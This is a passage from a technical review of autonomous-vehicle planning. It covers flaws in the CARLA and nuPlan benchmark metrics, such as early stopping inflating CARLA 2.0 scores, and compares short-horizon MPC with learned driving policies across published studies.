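Composite scores try to combine safety and progress in one number. The public leaderboard of the CARLA simulator multiplies route completion $R$ by an infraction factor $P$ between 0 and 1. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, each offence multiplies $P$ by a fixed number: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting another vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* replaces the product with

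$$P=\frac{1}{1+\sum_j c_j n_j},$$

where $n_j$ is the number of offences of type $j$ and $c_j$ is 1.0 for a pedestrian, 0.7 for a vehicle and 0.4 for a red light. Under both versions, the simulator ends the route if a car takes no action for 180 seconds. The car then keeps the score it has earned so far, with no deduction for getting stuck.

The table applies both formulas to five cars, ignoring a further penalty for driving more slowly than the surrounding traffic.

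| Car | Collisions | Route completion | Score, version 2.0 | Score, version 2.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Never leaves | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Gets stuck behind a lorry early on | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Gets stuck behind a lorry near the end | 0 | 80% | 80 | 80 |
| Finishes after hitting one vehicle | 1 | 100% | 60 | 59 |
| Finishes after hitting two vehicles | 2 | 100% | 36 | 42 |

The parked car ties for first place on collision count but comes last on the composite score, behind a car that hit two others. But the two cars stuck behind lorries made the same mistake, and their composite scores differ by a factor of eight only because the lorries stood in different places. Both count as failures in the success rate, since neither arrived.

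Average travel time leaves out timeouts if testers compute it only over successful runs. Suppose planner A finishes six easy routes in 40 seconds each and four hard ones in 120 seconds each, an average of 72 seconds. Planner B takes 45 seconds on each easy route and gets stuck on all the hard ones. Its average is 45 seconds, so it looks faster than A even though it was slower on every route it finished. On the routes that both planners finished, A averages 40 seconds and B averages 45. If the time limit is 300 seconds and every timeout counts as 300, A's average over all ten routes is still 72 seconds, but B's rises to 147.

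### When parking raised the score

Version 2.0 of CARLA's formula had a flaw that appeared on long routes. Suppose that infractions multiply a car's score by a factor $I$ per kilometre on average. After a fraction $x$ of a route $L$ kilometres long, its expected score is roughly

$$100\,x\,I^{\,xL}.$$

A car's driving score in the CARLA simulator rises in proportion to the distance it covers, but infractions shrink it exponentially. If infractions multiply the score by $I$ for each kilometre driven, the score peaks at $1/|\ln I|$ kilometres, and a car on a longer route scores best by stopping there. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) derived this in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* for their version of TransFuser++, a network that learns to drive by imitation. They estimated $I$ at 0.43, which puts the best stopping point 1.18 kilometres from the start.

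Zimmerlin and colleagues then tested the car on validation routes averaging 12 kilometres. Driving normally, it covered 68.5% of the distance and scored 0.96 out of 100. When they programmed it to stop for good after 1.5 kilometres, it covered only 11.5% but scored 5.10, although its driving had not improved. The good submissions to the official leaderboard had covered at most about 18% of their routes, so the team inferred that all of them stopped early, deliberately or not. Low completion could also mean that cars crashed or got stuck, but the CARLA team later confirmed that participants had been looking for the best moment to stop.

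CARLA introduced version 2.1 in March 2025 to end this practice. If infractions add $c$ per kilometre to the sum in the new formula, the expected score is $100x/(1+cxL)$, which keeps rising to the end of the route. A car can still gain by stopping if it foresees a particular danger. For example, a car with a clean record at 95% of the route gets a higher expected score by parking if its chance of hitting a pedestrian on the last stretch is above 10%, though a tester would probably want it to stop in that case.

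Zimmerlin and colleagues had proposed a different correction, which multiplies route completion by the infraction factor *per kilometre*, so that a longer drive with the same infraction rate always scores higher. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses this normalised score for the long validation routes.

### A short-horizon planner wins on nuPlan

The best-known evidence that a short horizon can be enough for ordinary driving comes from nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded traffic. Each scenario lasts 15 seconds. In *closed-loop* tests the planner drives the simulated car, while the other vehicles either replay their recorded movements or react using the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a rule that follows a lane and adjusts speed to keep a safe gap. The score is a weighted average of progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, multiplied by penalties for at-fault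 collisions, leaving the road, driving the wrong way and failing to make progress, most of which reduce it to zero. A parked car therefore cannot score well unless the recorded driver was also stationary.

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, tested a planner called PDM-Closed on 1,118 of these scenarios, a set known as Val14. A graph search first picks the sequence of lanes to follow. In each cycle, the planner then

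1. predicts that every other road user will keep its present velocity;
2. generates 15 proposals by combining five target speeds with three sideways positions: the lane's centre and one metre to either side;
3. simulates each proposal for four seconds with a kinematic bicycle model;
4. scores the results for safety, progress and comfort, and picks the best.

If even the best proposal leads to a collision within two seconds, the car brakes hard.

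Dauner and colleagues describe PDM-Closed as borrowing several concepts from MPC, but it chooses from a short list of proposals instead of optimising the actions. It lowers a proposal's score for predicted collisions, and it has no terminal set to guarantee that the car can stay safe beyond the planning horizon.

The planner scored 92 with reactive traffic, compared with 77 for IDM on its own and 72 for the best learned planner. With replayed traffic, the scores were 93, 76 and 73. Removing prediction lowered the reactive score the most, to 86, while removing the sideways positions lowered it by only three points. A version with a learned component for long-range forecasts won the 2023 nuPlan challenge against 24 other teams.

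Two features of the test favoured PDM-Closed. The planner's scoring function closely resembles nuPlan's metric, and most of the learned planners had trained to forecast where a human driver would go. Dauner and colleagues found that skill at this forecasting was negatively correlated with closed-loop driving performance. The similarity in scoring probably gave PDM-Closed only a small advantage. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) reports that a textbook planner, which picks from a grid of candidate trajectories using its own costs, came within 2.8 points of PDM-Closed in tests with replayed traffic.

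The scenarios also rarely required more than following a lane. At 15 m/s a car covers 225 metres in a 15-second run, too little to complete the 400-metre detour round the blocked street. Hallgarten, Zapata and colleagues (2024), in *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?*, examined the 51 Val14 scenarios in which PDM-Closed scored below 60. In 28 of them the low score was caused by a faulty starting position, an object that appeared from nowhere or unrealistic behaviour by the simulated traffic. None of the 51 required an interactive lane change.

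### Where following the lane is not enough

Hallgarten and colleagues therefore built interPlan, which adds obstacles, traffic or new destinations to recorded nuPlan scenes. It has 80 scenarios, ten each for construction zones, crash sites, jaywalkers, squeezing past a parked vehicle, overtaking one through the oncoming lane, and changing lanes in light, medium and heavy traffic. They tested the planners without further training. PDM-Closed still came first among the existing planners, but it scored 42 instead of 92, and zero at crash sites.

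The 30 lane-change scenarios come closest to a pure case of a vehicle that stays safe but does not arrive. The score in the table is the average over the three traffic densities. MOBIL is a rule that approves a lane change when the surrounding traffic allows it.

| Planner | Score | Reached the goal lane | No collision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IDM | 61 | 0% | 100% |
| PDM-Closed | 62 | 0% | 100% |
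| IDM with MOBIL | 54 | 52% | 80% |
| Language model choosing the lane for PDM-Closed | 70 | 43% | 87% |

In InterPlan's lane-change scenarios, PDM-Closed never hit anything and never reached the goal lane, yet it outscored the planner that reached that lane most often. InterPlan counts lane changes as one term in a weighted average, so a planner that misses all of them loses only part of its score. Getting stuck behind an obstacle multiplies the score by zero. PDM-Closed therefore scored 62 in the lane-change scenarios and zero in the obstacle scenarios, although it failed in both because it could not leave its lane.

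PDM-Closed does not change lanes because all 15 of its proposals stay within a metre of the centre of the current lane. Extending the four-second horizon to a minute would not add a lane change. The last row of the table supports this explanation. In that test, the language model Llama-7B picked a manoeuvre once a second, such as merging left or overtaking, and PDM-Closed planned the motion around the chosen lane. With the same short-horizon planner, the car reached the goal lane in 43% of scenarios, although it also began to have collisions. It still got stuck at times because the language model kept switching between overtaking and waiting.

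PDM-Lite, a related planner for CARLA that Zimmerlin and colleagues used to generate training data, supports the same conclusion. It predicts the motion of other vehicles only two seconds ahead. When a scenario requires leaving the lane, the software shifts a short section of the route sideways before the car reaches it. PDM-Lite covered 92% of the distance on the 12-kilometre validation routes. It had exact information about its surroundings, which a real car would lack, but its horizon was no longer than PDM-Closed's.

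On interPlan, the horizon seemed to affect only safety. In the jaywalker scenarios, PDM-Closed scored 48 and plain IDM scored 66. Hallgarten and colleagues attribute the lower score partly to PDM-Closed evaluating speeds over only two seconds. In two of the ten scenarios, a collision was unavoidable by the time the pedestrian came within that two-second horizon.

### The benchmarks in 2026

Learned planners have since caught up on Val14. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines PDM-Closed with a learned planner, FlowDrive\*, and chooses the better of the two planners' proposals at every step. FlowDrive\* adds rule-based processing to FlowDrive, which is purely learned. The table shows scores with reactive traffic, all taken from the comparison in *Mosaic* except the one *TerraZero* reports for its own policy.

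| Planner | Type | Val14 | interPlan |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Replay of the human driver | recording | 80.3 | 14.8 |
| PDM-Closed | rules | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | imitation | 82.4 | 24.7 |
| FlowDrive | imitation | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| GIGAFLOW | self-play | 93.8 | – |
| *TerraZero* | self-play | 94.19 | – |
| Mosaic | rules and imitation | 94.18 | 54.1 |

The 2023 finding that a simple rule-based planner beats learned ones therefore no longer holds for policies trained by self-play. But the best planners' scores on Val14 are now too close to rank them. One scenario with a score of zero lowers the average by 0.09 points, far more than the difference between the top two. Le Large and colleagues also inspected Mosaic's 16 remaining at-fault collisions and judged that no planner could have avoided ten of them.

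Planners still have plenty of room to improve on interPlan. Mosaic addresses the problem of stopping being penalized too lightly by multiplying each proposal's score by a factor that falls to zero if the car makes no progress along its route. At crash sites, PDM-Closed and FlowDrive\* each scored zero alone, but the combination scored 29.8, so it must have got past at least three of the ten. Among purely learned planners, *ExecDiffuser* (2026) reports an overall interPlan score of 38.4. The version of the test matters when comparing papers, because *G2DP* (2026) describes a set of 335 scenarios under the same name.

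The ranking also depends on how the other traffic behaves. *nuPlan-R* (2025) replaced the IDM traffic with learned driver models that can swerve a little to make room. On one set of scenarios, PDM-Closed fell from 75.2 to 67.3 and Diffusion Planner rose from 68.8 to 75.7. That set put PDM-Closed at a disadvantage because the scenarios were chosen to be hard for it.

CARLA results depend heavily on route length. Bench2Drive, a widely used test, has 220 routes of about 150 metres, each with one dangerous situation. With its estimated infraction factor of 0.43 per kilometre, TransFuser++ would score about 88 over 150 metres and about 0.02 over ten kilometres under the version 2.0 formula. It actually scored 84 on Bench2Drive. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) lists several newer systems that use language models and score about 78. One of them, SpaceDrive+, completed only 55%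 of the routes without a fault.

Short routes also reveal little about getting stuck. *Expand-and-Prune* (2026) notes that Fail2Drive, another short-route test, doesn't report route completion separately because cars can nearly always finish. Slow driving can also go unnoticed. Bench2Drive compares the car's speed with that of nearby traffic but leaves the result out of the driving score, according to *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026).

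On long routes, collisions are still the main problem. Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, added a collision-warning network to TransFuser++ and raised its driving score by 14%. Wizwand's *Autonomous Driving on CARLA Town 13 Leaderboard 2.1 (val)*, which collects published results, lists scores of 4.4 before and 5.1 after, with about 1.6 collisions per kilometre in both cases. The improved car covered 42% of the distance.

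Koran and colleagues also found that many of the timeouts and blocked cars in CARLA's logs resulted directly from an earlier collision, so a high timeout count there doesn't necessarily mean that a planner is too cautious. *BLUE* (2026) recommends reading route completion and the infraction factor together, since a low driving score can come from either. For a car that is safe but stuck, completion is low and the infraction factor is close to 1. Testers should still check each run, because averages can mix cars that stopped safely with ones that finished after several crashes.

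### Robotaxis that stopped in traffic

Public roads have no fixed routes or time limits, so the evidence consists mostly of complaints, police reports and recalls. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation of hundreds of incidents involving Waymo's driverless taxis. San Francisco officials told CNN that police officers frequently had to help with stalled cars. Austin city leaders said that Waymo cars had obstructed emergency services, including during the response to a mass shooting in March 2026. Waymo replied that such incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* (Hogan) reports that the company issued a recall on November 20 because of problems with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where a person directs traffic.

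These records show that cars can cause harm by standing still, but they can't show that a short planning horizon was the cause. Waymo's planner is proprietary, and the reports don't describe its horizon, its cost function or the plans it rejected. A car may also stop because it has misread the scene, because a traffic rule requires it to, because its predictions are too cautious, or because it is waiting for remote staff. During a San Francisco power cut in December 2025, cars were seeking confirmation from remote staff at intersections, according to an earlier story that Maxwell links to. Some failures weren't stops at all. Some cars drove into floodwater, and Hogan describes one that tried to pass a police car that was deliberately holding back freeway traffic. To find out why a particular car stopped, an investigator would need its log from that moment, including the alternatives it evaluated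 and any messages exchanged with remote staff.

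## What direct comparisons have found

Researchers can compare MPC and a learned policy directly by running both on the same task and recording every run. In a fair test, both controllers have the same objective, vehicle model, information and computing budget. Hardly any published comparisons meet all four conditions, and many record crashing and never arriving as the same kind of failure.

### One cost function for both controllers

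Lin and colleagues' car-following experiments came closest to comparing MPC and a learned policy under the same conditions. They trained the policy on the same three-variable model that their MPC used, with the same cost function and command rate (ten per second). Neither controller had hard constraints. The main remaining difference was that the policy's training discounted later costs by 1% per step.

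The cost function gives equal weight to three terms: the error in the gap to the car ahead (relative to 15 metres), the commanded acceleration (relative to 3 m/s²) and the jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. As a benchmark, the team optimised a whole episode at once. In one test, the car starts five metres too far back while the car ahead pulls away at 5 m/s.

| Controller | Cost above the benchmark | Computing time for the episode |
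|---|---:|---:|
| MPC, 2.5 s horizon | 1,413% | 99 s |
| MPC, 2.7 s horizon | 1,370% | 70 s |
| MPC, 2.8 s horizon | 2.2% | 66 s |
| MPC, 5 s horizon | about 0% | 182 s |
| Learned policy | 2.6% | 0.7 s |

The cost function explains why extending the horizon by a tenth of a second cut the cost by a factor of about 14. Speeding up by 1 m/s adds as much cost as being five metres off the desired gap for one second. It also reduces the gap error by one metre immediately, because the desired gap grows with speed, and by another metre every second after that. Over a horizon of $T$ seconds, this saves $T + T^2/2$ metre-seconds, which exceeds 5 only if $T$ is above about 2.3. Jerk and the time needed to gain speed raise the threshold to nearly three seconds.

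Below that threshold, the controller minimizes its cost function by letting the other car go. It makes the same choice in every later cycle, however far behind the car falls. Over 20 seconds, a car that never sped up would accumulate about 16 times the cost of one that followed a good plan, and the controller with the 2.5-second horizon accumulated 15 times the benchmark cost. This is a very simple case of horizon myopia, in which the car is in no danger but never catches up. Lin and colleagues attribute the sudden change to their cost function, which is almost an absolute value. With a quadratic cost, performance improved more gradually as the horizon grew.

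Across 75 ordinary starting states, the policy's cost was 5.8% above the benchmark, while MPC with a five-second horizon was within 0.1%. When another car cut in and left a gap 10 to 20 metres too short, a situation outside the policy's training range, the policy's cost rose to 17.2% above the benchmark, while MPC's excess stayed near zero.

The ranking reversed in a detailed Toyota Prius simulation that included the 0.2-second delay missing from MPC's model. MPC's cost was 7.5% higher than the policy's on a city driving cycle and 52.2% higher on a highway cycle. MPC kept the gap closer to its target, but with much more jerk. An engineer could have measured the delay and added it to the model, so the result shows that model error affected this policy less than this MPC.

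*Comparing Model-Based and Data-Driven Controllers for an Autonomous Vehicle Task* (López Pulgarín, Irmak and colleagues, 2018) compared the two methods on lane keeping with a speed limit. The controller took over after a human driver left the lane or drove too fast. The task has no distant destination, so it can't show whether a safe controller would fail to reach one.

A survey by Reiter and colleagues lists 17 practical comparisons of MPC and reinforcement learning published between 2009 and 2024. Only six involve vehicles or mobile robots, and only two of those include real-world experiments. Where the model was known, most authors reported that MPC did better, though often by a small margin, such as under 4% in a power system and a thermal energy system, and 16% in heating a building. Some reported that learning did better where the model was poor, but they had not tried robust control.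 The survey's table doesn't record whether the two methods shared an objective or how often a vehicle failed to arrive.

### A better optimiser or a better objective

One controller can outperform another because it finds a better solution to the same problem, or because it solves a problem closer to the real task. Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) tried to separate these explanations in *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, using racing drones that had to fly through seven gates in order as fast as possible.

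The study compared a learned policy with two forms of MPC. The trajectory-tracking controller followed a time-optimal trajectory that took hours to compute beforehand. The contouring controller followed a reference path and set its own speed along it. The learned policy had no reference path. Its reward at each step was how much closer the drone had come to the next gate, minus a small penalty for rotating quickly. A collision subtracted 10 from the reward, and finishing added 10.

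The table gives success rates, with average lap times in brackets.

| Drone | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Simulated, simple model | 44% (4.92 s) | 76% (5.03 s) | 100% (5.14 s) |
| Simulated, realistic aerodynamics | 0% | 20% (5.34 s) | 100% (5.26 s) |
| Real | 0% | 50% (5.54 s) | 85% (5.35 s) |

The failures were crashes and missed gates, so this comparison does not show a planner staying safe but failing to reach its goal. The real drone crashed immediately after launch when tracking a trajectory, because a time-optimal trajectory uses all the available thrust and leaves none for corrections. An earlier version of that controller, limited to less than full thrust, had completed every flight in 6.12 seconds. MPC could therefore finish the course reliably if its laps took 14% more time than the policy's.

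To test the optimisers, Song and colleagues trained a policy to minimise the same quadratic tracking cost as the MPC, with the same weights. After training converged, the policy still had a higher average tracking loss than the MPC on both simulated drones. Both controllers matched the optimal lap time on the simple model but failed with realistic aerodynamics.

To test the objectives, the researchers trained two policies with the same learning algorithm, one using the tracking cost and the other using the reward for progress towards the gates. Both policies did well on the simple model. With realistic aerodynamics, the tracking policy failed, while the progress policy passed every gate. The researchers concluded that learning had performed better because it could optimise a better objective, not because it was a better optimiser.

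Their explanation is that a tracking cost penalises lateness, so a drone that has fallen behind schedule may hit the edge of a gate by cutting a corner to catch up. Under the progress reward, the drone can pass through the gate a little later at no extra risk. The learned value function for that reward was low near gate edges and high on safe approaches.

### How far the drone result reaches

The two experiments fill three of the four cells in a simple grid.

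| | Track the trajectory | Make progress towards the gates |
|---|---|---|
| MPC | Lower tracking loss; failed with realistic aerodynamics | Not tested |
| Reinforcement learning | Higher tracking loss; failed with realistic aerodynamics | Passed every gate |

Song and colleagues left out the fourth combination, optimal control with the progress reward, because that reward is not convex and classic optimal control cannot handle it. MPPI can, so someone could use it to test this combination.

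A short horizon would probably cause trouble there. Before the drone reaches a gate, the progress terms in a plan cancel in pairs, leaving

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N}\big(\lVert g-p_{k-1}\rVert-\lVert g-p_k\rVert\big)=\lVert g-p_0\rVert-\lVert g-p_N\rVert ,$$

where $g$ is the centre of the gate and $p_k$ is the drone's position at step $k$. Apart from the rotation penalty, the planner would only try to end its plan as close to the gate as possible. It would have no reason to prepare for the next gate until that gate came within the horizon. On the test track, where two gates are stacked vertically, it might fly through the upper one too fast to turn back through the lower one.

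The learned policy avoids this because its training adds up rewards over much more of the race. Its advantage comes from both a better objective and a longer horizon, and the experiment does not separate their effects. The tracking MPC needed a long horizon less because the computed trajectory already accounted for every gate.

The contouring results, which involve no learning, support the importance of the objective. Both MPC controllers used online optimisation, but the one that could set its own timing succeeded more often on all three drones. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the objective either, because the two controllers followed different references.

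The policy in the main comparison also had an advantage in training, which could vary the drone's drag and thrust at random so that the policy learned to cope with errors in the model. Neither MPC controller accounted for uncertainty in a comparable way. The experiment on objectives did not use this random variation, so the progress reward alone was enough to get the policy through the realistic simulation. It is harder to say how much the random variation contributed to the 85% success rate on the real drone.

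Later work on racing cars is broadly consistent with the result. *On learning racing policies with reinforcement learning* (Czechmanowski, Węgrzynowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that a learned policy beat both MPC and an expert human driver at racing a one-eighth-scale car. MPC had the lowest off-track error of the three. The policy's reward consisted of progress along the track and a penalty for leaving it.

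Other racing results show how much a learned policy's performance depends on its training. *Learning from Simulation, Racing in Reality* (Chisari, Liniger and colleagues, 2020) found that MPC outperformed a policy trained only in simulation. After three more hours of training on the real miniature car, the policy's lap times were similar to MPC's, and it broke the track limits half as often. Engineers could also use three hours of driving data to improve an MPC's model. In *Learn-to-Race* (2021), a simulated racing benchmark, MPC completed 69.5% of the course on average and the learned policy 11.8%, even though the policy's reward included a bonus for staying near the centre of the track.

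In *Race to Recovery*, Ilie, Cabral and Givigi (2026) more directly challenge the idea that the objective decides everything. They studied cars that had already lost control, for example by sliding on ice. The controller had to bring the car back to nearly straight driving without leaving a 2.2-metre-wide lane. They tested 294 starting states in simulation, many far more extreme than any in training.

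| Controller | States recovered, out of 294 |
|---|---:|
| Steering-only path tracker | 38 |
| MPC | 43 |
| Policy trained on recovery only | 94 |
| Policy trained on racing only | 95 |
| Policy trained on racing, then recovery | 109 |

The policy trained directly on recovery did no better than one trained only to race, because racing had taught the second policy to control a drift. Performance depended on training experience as well as the objective. With the same learning algorithm and final reward, starting from the racing policy raised the number of recoveries from 94 to 109. Training on a wider range of starting states instead lowered it to 87.

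The MPC result is weaker evidence about MPC in general. To run in real time, the controller used a model that included only the tyres' sideways forces, while the policies trained with a fuller tyre model. The controller's cost function also penalised sideways velocity, which is a large part of drifting. Ilie and colleagues say they do not claim to beat the best MPC built for drifting.

The transferred policy was tested on a one-tenth-scale car, but there it was compared only with the path tracker. From the hardest of three starting states, the policy recovered in 15 of 30 runs and the path tracker in none. A failed run in the simulation could mean that the car left the lane or ran out of time or road, so the totals don't show how many cars were safe but had not recovered.

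### MPC that crashed but did not wait

A busy intersection is a good place to test whether short-horizon planners are generally safe but hesitant. Rahmani, Körpe and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios via Coupled Model Predictive Control*, simulated a car turning left across traffic at an intersection without signals. Each of three controllers drove 3,000 episodes, divided equally among light, moderate and heavy traffic. The learned policy was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy-gradient method. In the hybrid, a PPO policy chose the reference speed and MPC controlled the car.

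| Controller | Arrived | Collided | Timed out or left the road |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MPC | 76.6% | 23.1% | 0.3% |
| PPO policy | 70.2% | 24.7% | 5.1% |
| Hybrid | 81.6% | 18.2% | 0.2% |

MPC collided in almost a quarter of its runs and nearly always arrived when it did not collide, which contradicts the simple story that a short-horizon planner stays safe but fails to reach its goal. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that MPC sometimes reacted too conservatively and timed out, but at most 10 of its 3,000 runs can have timed out, even with a limit of only 13 seconds. The hybrid arrived in 149 more runs than MPC and collided in 146 fewer, so the reduction in collisions accounts for almost the entire gain.

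The collisions are unsurprising given the controller's design. It planned 1.6 seconds ahead with a nominal speed of 10 m/s. Braking to a stop from that speed at 5 m/s² takes two seconds, and nothing required a plan to end in a safe state. When the controller predicted a collision, assuming that other cars would keep their speed and direction, it lowered the reference speed to zero, but matching that speed was only one term in the cost function. The other cars took no action to avoid collisions, and the simulator produced some situations in which no controller could have avoided a crash.

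A similar rule left the car stuck behind the parked truck. At the intersection, the danger signal cleared as traffic moved on, which may be why the rule caused so little waiting there.

A longer horizon did not help the PPO policy either. Its discount factor of 0.99, at ten steps per second, gave it an effective horizon of ten seconds, about six times the length of MPC's plans. It collided about as often as MPC and sometimes drove off the road. Unlike the hybrid, it had to learn steering and acceleration as well as when to go.

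The reward for both learning systems could favor waiting over arriving. A stationary car in the middle of its lane, with no other car nearby, could earn 0.5 per step. With eight seconds left, stopping just short of the destination was worth about 28 after discounting, compared with 20 for arriving. Only 7 of the hybrid's 3,000 runs ended in a timeout or off the road, so it did not exploit this.

MPC minimised deviations from a reference trajectory, while the PPO policy and the hybrid were trained on rewards for arrival, speed, comfort and distance from other cars. The hybrid's policy could also observe how much of the episode remained. MPC took 38 milliseconds to compute each step, and the PPO policy took 0.7. The hybrid took only 0.3 milliseconds longer than MPC, so extra computing while driving is unlikely to explain its better results.

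Rahmani and colleagues then tested all three controllers on a motorway merge without retraining them. The PPO policy left the road in every one of 3,000 runs. MPC and the hybrid succeeded every time in light and moderate traffic. In the heaviest traffic, MPC succeeded in 87.8% of runs and the hybrid in 83.3%, so the speeds the hybrid had learned at the intersection now put it at a slight disadvantage.

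The PPO result is dramatic but narrow, because the policy had trained at a single intersection. Its inputs also included positions in global coordinates, which may have made a new road layout especially difficult for the policy to handle, whereas MPC steered along a reference path for the new road.

Other merging studies also found that MPC was not reliably safe. *Deep Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Mixed Traffic* (2021) reports MPC collision rates of 3% in light and medium traffic and 40% in heavy traffic. It attributes the collisions to differences between the MPC's model and the simulator, which grew with the number of vehicles.

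*Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared learned policies with an MPC that had a linear vehicle model and a ten-step horizon. The policies avoided collisions more often, by 10 percentage points when the other car came from the side and by up to 50 when it came head-on. With ten trials per scenario, a difference of 10 points is one trial. The policy took 0.2 milliseconds to compute each command, and the MPC took 13.2. Success meant avoiding the other car, so the test did not measure whether the controlled car would have reached a destination.

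In *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Saxena, Bae and colleagues (2019) compared MPC with a learned policy on lane changes among closely spaced but cooperative drivers. The two MPC versions succeeded in 28% and 36% of runs, and the learned policy in 90%. The MPC cars may have waited for gaps that never opened, but the success rates alone don't show whether they waited or crashed.

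Lin and colleagues point out that the controllers in that study also had different cost functions. MPC used a quadratic cost, while the policy's reward included linear and absolute-value terms. In a second experiment, MPC with a neural network that predicted the other drivers' movements succeeded in 99% of runs, under a more relaxed definition of success. Better predictions explain some of the gap, unless the relaxed definition accounts for all of the improvement.

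### A planner with no collisions and a low return

*Q-Guided Stein Variational Model Predictive Control via RL-informed Policy Prior* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on a two-dimensional navigation task in which a simulated point mass had to reach a fixed goal among obstacles. One planner had no collisions but a *return*, or total reward, of −684.5. The paper's own method had a return of −206.6, with collisions in 5.49% of time steps. At first glance, the planner seems to have stayed safe without reaching the goal.

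Both planners used Stein variational MPC, which improves many candidate plans at once while pushing them apart so that they do not all settle on the same route. The new method added a learned policy to suggest the starting plans and a learned value function to score them. The ordinary planner used a hand-designed cost function instead. Cai and colleagues tested it with two budgets.

| Planner | Horizon | Candidate plans | Time steps in collision | Return | Time per command |
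|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary, small budget | 5 steps | 10 | 22.5% | −1,998.4 | 15.5 ms |
| Ordinary, large budget | 50 steps | 100 | 0% | −684.5 | 79.9 ms |
| With learned guidance | 5 steps | 10 | 5.49% | −206.6 | 24.6 ms |

The long-horizon planner had no collisions. With a five-step horizon, the ordinary planner was in collision more than a fifth of the time and had by far the lowest return of the three. This is evidence that a short horizon can be unsafe, at least when the planner has no terminal constraint and few candidate plans.

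The return of −684.5 also does not establish that the vehicle failed to arrive. Cai and colleagues show a run in which the planner took a wider route around the obstacles, and they give no arrival rate for this task. A purely learned policy had a similar return, −719, but spent 28% of its time steps in collision, so similar returns can evidently result from very different behaviour. TD-MPC, another planner with a learned value function, had a return of −219.4 with collisions in only 1.17% of steps, so a high return did not require frequent collisions.

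The pattern does appear in the same paper's experiment with a simulated robot arm. Without obstacles, the ordinary planner with the five-step horizon reached the target in every run. When rigid obstacles blocked the direct path, it never achieved a measurable success rate, although it was in collision during only 2.87% of time steps.

The larger budget raised the arm's success rate to 20%, but collisions rose to 20.9% of time steps. The standard deviation of the success rate was 40 percentage points, which is what four complete successes and 16 complete failures would give. With learned guidance and five steps, the arm succeeded in 82.6% of runs and was in collision 2.42% of the time. The small-budget planner matched the guided planner in horizon, candidate plans and rounds of improvement, which makes this a much better comparison than the navigation one. However, the guidance changes both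 the starting plans and the scoring, so the comparison can't separate their effects, and results from a robot arm may not apply to vehicles.

The 20-robot test by Han and colleagues is still the clearest case for mobile robots. With four refinements per cycle, no robots collided under either fixed or learned settings, but the timeout rate was 71% with fixed settings and 0% with learned ones. Both versions used the same vehicle model, horizon and solver, so this comparison isolates the cause of the timeouts better than most.

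### Results and confounds

| Comparison | Result | Objective | Model and information | Computing | Safe without arriving? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, car following | MPC slightly better with an exact model and a long horizon; policy better with large model errors | Same, except for discounting | Same | Policy far faster once trained | Probably, for MPC with horizons of 2.7 s or less |
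| Song and colleagues, main drone comparison | 0% and 50% for MPC, 85% for the policy on the real drone | Different | Same basic model; policy could also train on varied versions | Different | No; crashes and missed gates |
| Song and colleagues, tracking test | Lower tracking loss for MPC | Same | Same basic model | Different | No |
| Ilie and colleagues, loss of control | 43 recoveries for MPC, 109 for the best policy | Different | Simpler tyre model for MPC | MPC limited by real-time solving | Types of failure not separated |
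| Rahmani and colleagues, intersection | 76.6% arrivals for MPC, 70.2% for PPO, 81.6% for the hybrid | Different for MPC; same reward for PPO and hybrid | Hybrid also observed the time left | MPC and hybrid nearly equal; PPO far faster | Almost never; MPC mostly arrived or collided |
| Saxena and colleagues, dense traffic | 28% and 36% for MPC, 90% for the policy | Different | MPC depended on predictions of other drivers; policy did not | Not compared | Possible; success rates alone can't show it |
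| Cai and colleagues, navigation | No collisions but a low return for long-horizon MPC | Hand-designed cost against learned values | Exact dynamics available | More for the long-horizon planner | Unknown; arrivals not reported |
| Cai and colleagues, robot arm with obstacles | No measurable success for short-horizon MPC, 82.6% with learned guidance | Hand-designed cost against learned values | Learned guidance drew on earlier training | Same planning budget; guidance added time | Yes, apart from a few collisions |
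| Han and colleagues, 20 robots | 71% timeouts with fixed settings, 0% with learned ones | Same terms, different weights | Same model; learned settings responded to neighbours | Same solver and refinements | Yes |

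## Giving the planner an estimate of what lies beyond its horizon

A planner that looks only a few seconds ahead can still head for a distant goal if its cost function accounts for the rest of the journey. A global planner, which searches a map for a complete route, can supply this information without learning. Engineers can also train a network to estimate the remaining cost, or to adjust the costs the planner assigns within its horizon.

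### Following a path from a global planner

A reference path lets the cost function reward progress along a route round an obstacle, which is how Lorenzen and colleagues' robot got past the box. The MPPI controller in *Structured Perception Representations for Off-road Dynamics Learning* (2026) uses the same idea on rough ground. It scores each sampled trajectory by how many metres of the reference path the trajectory covers and how closely it follows the path's shape, subject to limits on speed and lateral acceleration.

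A single path can fail as a guide because it gives the planner no information about the rest of the map. Suppose a robot's path runs along the left side of a long hedge, and a passer-by forces the robot to the right side just before the hedge begins. The cost function pulls the robot left, toward the hedge, and the collision constraint stops it. The robot may stand there indefinitely, even though the right side is clear and leads to the same goal.

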